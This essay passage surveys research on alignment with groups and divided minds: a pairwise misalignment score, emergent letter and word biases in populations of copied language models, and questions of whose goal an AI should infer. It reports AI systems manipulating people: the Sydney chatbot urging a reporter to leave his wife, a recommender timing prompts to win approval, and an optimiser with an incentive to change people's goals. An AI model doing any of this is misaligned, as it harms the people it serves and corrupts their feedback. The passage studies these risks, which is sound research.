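Some researchers leave the group's goal aside and measure how much its members' goals conflict. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for groups of people, AI systems or both. For one area of life, such as buying groceries, it is the average over all pairs of members of

c(g<sub>i</sub>, g<sub>j</sub>) × √(w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>)

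Here c is the probability that the two members' goals are incompatible, and each weight w, from 0 to 1, is how much a member cares about that area. If every weight is 1 and any two different goals are incompatible, the score is the probability that two members picked at random have different goals.

Their example is a shop with an AI system that recommends products to a customer. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to clear its stock, and the recommender is trying to make the customer's bill as large as possible. Their weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Kierans and colleagues assign these conflict values:

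| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The score is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, averaging 0.26. Keeping the areas separate is useful because the average can hide the fact that the same recommender can save a customer time on the weekly shop and talk her into buying holiday decorations late at night. In another example, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the score covers eight kinds of traffic event. If the car's and the pedestrian's goals conflict completely in all eight, the score is 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about things like the car's speed.

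The score also depends on how many members of each kind there are. Copies of the recommender never conflict with one another, so adding copies adds harmonious pairs. With ten copies instead of one, the score for household goods falls from 0.42 to about 0.15, although the customer is no better off. Kierans and colleagues assume that every member is equally likely to be picked. They mention that this could be changed, but advise against it because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly. Treating members equally makes sense for people, but when AI copies are easy to make, it favours whoever runs the most copies.

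Computing the score requires the goals, the weights and the conflict values, which are much of what an observer would want to find out. Kierans and colleagues say that how to learn an agent's goals remains an open question. They also leave out power, so a retailer that controls the recommender counts the same as a customer who can only close the app. Each member can have only one goal per area. For a person torn over whether to eat a cookie, they suggest splitting the area into "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie", then combining the two preferences with an aggregation rule for a single person, which they leave for future work.

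### Populations of language models

Copies of a model may also behave differently in a group than they do alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents. All the agents in a group ran the same language model, which was one of three versions of Meta's Llama or one version of Anthropic's Claude. In each step, two agents chosen at random each named a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention the larger group.

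All the populations settled on a single letter, including one of 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even though a match earned the same points whatever the letter. This happened even with models that had shown no preference when choosing for the first time.

To find out why, the researchers gave agents only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time with no memories and 48.7% after one interaction, both consistent with no preference, but 56.3% after two. The agents were reacting differently to mirror-image histories. After trying M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent went back to M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. As M became more common, agents using it matched more often and kept using it, until all the agents used it.

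Every agent's instructions made M and Q equally good, so a weighted sum of the agents' scores gives the population no reason to prefer either. Yet someone who credited the population with a preference for M could predict its behaviour quite well. When the researchers added agents that always used the other letter, it took more of them to overturn an agreement on M than an agreement on Q. With Llama 3.1, a population that started out agreed on Q switched to M without any such agents. But the agents could only name letters, so the experiment can't show whether the population would find other ways to bring M about. The researchers call the population's tendency towards M a "bias", which seems safer than calling it a "goal".

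Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. They also argued that agreement was trivial, because agents repeat whatever worked last time. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that different pairs first agree on different letters, so a population whose agents simply repeated their first success would never reach agreement. They also asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Their reply is good on the question of bias, because nobody can predict which letter will win just from knowing that such games end in agreement. Training data may still explain why the models react unevenly to Q and M, but an observer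 can predict the outcome without knowing the cause of that unevenness.

A group's preference can also depend on how many copies of a model it contains. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations of different sizes. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents had alone, or create one where they had none. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight" on their own, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Models that behaved almost identically alone could also diverge in groups. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled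 on "his".

Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. GPT agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but as the population grew, the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. For most models and word pairs, the same word always won once the population passed a certain size. That size was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

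The populations' behaviour changed with their size alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a group's goal is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If all the members are copies with the same utilities, the sum ranks the options as each member does, however many copies there are. A company that tested ten agents and then deployed a thousand could get a different result without changing the agents.

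Flint and colleagues could predict these outcomes from the agents' individual responses, so the bias did depend on the members, but testing them only without memories would not have revealed it. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about agents on a simulated social network. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. An agent almost never did so when 2 of 10 accounts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The proportion is the same in both cases, so a test that recorded only proportions would miss the difference.

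Baumann and Starnini measured one agent's responses to each post for each combination of the number of contacts and the number of sharers, with 200 queries per combination. They used the results to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 agents, and the predictions were accurate apart from two posts that spread slightly earlier than predicted. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often wrong. They overestimated how easily three of the posts would spread and missed the sudden spread of a fourth on a network where most agents had few contacts.

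That post read "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", and on the sparse network it reached about 73% of the agents from a starting group of under 2%. The population's apparent support for gun rights depended partly on who was connected to whom, because the post stood out mainly among agents with few contacts. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. Among agents with many contacts, the four posts did about equally well.

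These experiments used language models rather than people, but they support Kulveit's suggestion that studying people one at a time can be misleading when they respond to one another. They don't show what happens in a group like Ana's, because every population consisted of copies of one model. Baumann and Starnini used a small model that had no memory and was told to maximise engagement. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined a real incident from that July in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and tried to work out what a large group of OpenAI's agents had been trying to achieve.

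### When the AI system does the inferring

An AI system may also have to infer the goal of the people it serves. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* distinguishes four things that alignment could mean when a person's mind has parts with conflicting goals:

- The AI system goes by what the person does or approves of, without asking questions.
- It goes by the person's answers and choices, and can ask questions.
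- It learns the whole system, including how the parts settle their conflicts. For example, developers might train a large neural network on data about people to predict what they would want.
- It tries to do what the person wants it to do, and has to work out for itself what that means.

The same options exist for a system that serves Ana and Ben. If it never asks questions, it learns only what the winner of their arguments wants. Asking questions lets it learn what both want, but according to the essay, the choice of question can give different parts more or less of a voice. Two reasonable questions can bring out different options even when both people answer honestly. If the system asks "Is there anything you couldn't accept?", Ben rules out X and Ana rules out Z, which leaves Y. If it asks "What would you like most?", they name X and Z, and Y never comes up.

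Timing can have the same effect on one person. The customer who buys decorations at midnight might say then that she wants them and say the next morning that she doesn't. A system that needed her approval could learn to ask at midnight. It could also show her the decorations when she was most likely to respond, without asking at all. According to the essay, the difference between asking and not asking may therefore disappear in practice if the system's actions influence the feedback it gets.

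Learning the whole system avoids relying on a few questions, but developers would presumably want the AI to reason further than the person can. According to the essay, the parts may not all grow at the same rate. If a person's wish for status is easier to compute than their idea of a good friendship, more computing power could upset the balance between them. The last option leaves most of the work to the AI system. The essay describes a risk that the system could end up aligned with just one part of the person, in a way that seemed consistent from that part's point of view.

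In 2023, *The self-unalignment problem* argued that designers can't put off this choice, because existing systems make it implicitly. Its example is Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. This went against his presumed wish to stay married, but it gave him the great story he also wanted. Microsoft was divided too. One part of the company may have enjoyed the attention, another worried about bad publicity, and another cared only about shareholders.

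The post doesn't claim that Sydney understood any of this. It argues that almost any behaviour counts as aligned with somebody if we can choose afterwards which part of them to listen to. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, because we can make up beliefs and desires for it that fit whatever it does. A designer who says in advance how the system should treat conflicting wishes makes a claim that could turn out to be false.

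### Pressure to agree

An AI system can serve people more easily when they agree. In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group argued that, under some definitions of alignment, an apparently aligned AI system would have a reason to make its principal less divided, and that putting people under this kind of pressure could be dangerous. Suppose a system tries to maximise the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities. With their present goals, the highest sum it can achieve is 11, from Y. If it could persuade Ben to want exactly what Ana wants, X would give them 10 each, for a sum of 20. The system would therefore have a strong reason to change Ben's goals, or Ana's, since giving her Ben's goals would work just as well. Either change would also count as a success under Kierans and colleagues' score, because two people with the same goal have no conflict.

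Becoming less divided can be good. The 2018 essay says that, other things being equal, it seems safer to align AI with people who are not at odds with themselves. Someone who resolves an inner conflict by thinking it through may be glad they did. The essay also describes a worse way for a system under pressure to become consistent, in which one part takes control and eliminates the others.

Designers could remove the incentive by judging results by the goals people had at the start. Turning Ben into a supporter of X would then be pointless, because X gives the pair only 10 by his original utilities, less than Y. But the system would also have to ignore Ben if he changed his mind for good reasons of his own. Designers could instead ask which changes he would welcome, but Ben might object before being persuaded and be grateful afterwards, each time endorsing the goals he has at that point.

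*The self-unalignment problem* makes a general form of this objection, that taking account of people's preferences about their own preferences may lead to many different stable results. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, accepts this and thinks that plenty of those results are good. In his view, any method that claims to find a single right answer has a bias built into it somewhere, and we need a way of reasoning that we trust by our own standards. Kulveit replied that he was less worried about having several possible results than about starting a process that nobody understands. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that each decided how to train the next. Steiner conceded the point. They seem to agree that the process matters more than whether it has a unique result, but this leaves open how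 to tell when a process deserves trust.

Another commenter, avturchin, proposed giving up on inferring human values and building systems that do what people say without causing damage. Matthew Opitz answered that people disagree about what counts as damage, for example whether cosmetic surgery does. Kulveit added that almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict reading could require the system to do nothing. He also thinks doing what people say just means following whichever of their conflicting wishes won. This seems right, but it may be less of a problem for small requests. If Ana and Ben ask for a table by the window, their deeper conflicts probably don't matter.

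A commenter on the 2018 essay was more optimistic, writing that it would be good news if a mind really were a collection of agents with their own utility functions. Aligning an AI system with them would then be "not too hard", given a reasonable way to divide utility fairly between them. This approach is sensible for Ana and Ben, because a fair division could protect Ben from being outvoted or talked out of his goals without requiring them to become more alike. It still needs some of the judgements that social choice theory requires, such as what each would get if they failed to agree.

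Equal shares are harder to apply to the parts of a mind, because nobody knows how many parts there are. Suppose a person has one part that wants to work and another that wants to rest. Equal shares give each part half of the person's time. If we describe the wish to rest as two parts, one that wants to sleep and one that wants to read novels, work gets only a third. As with Ana's and Ben's assistants, the result depends on how many times we count what may be the same goal.
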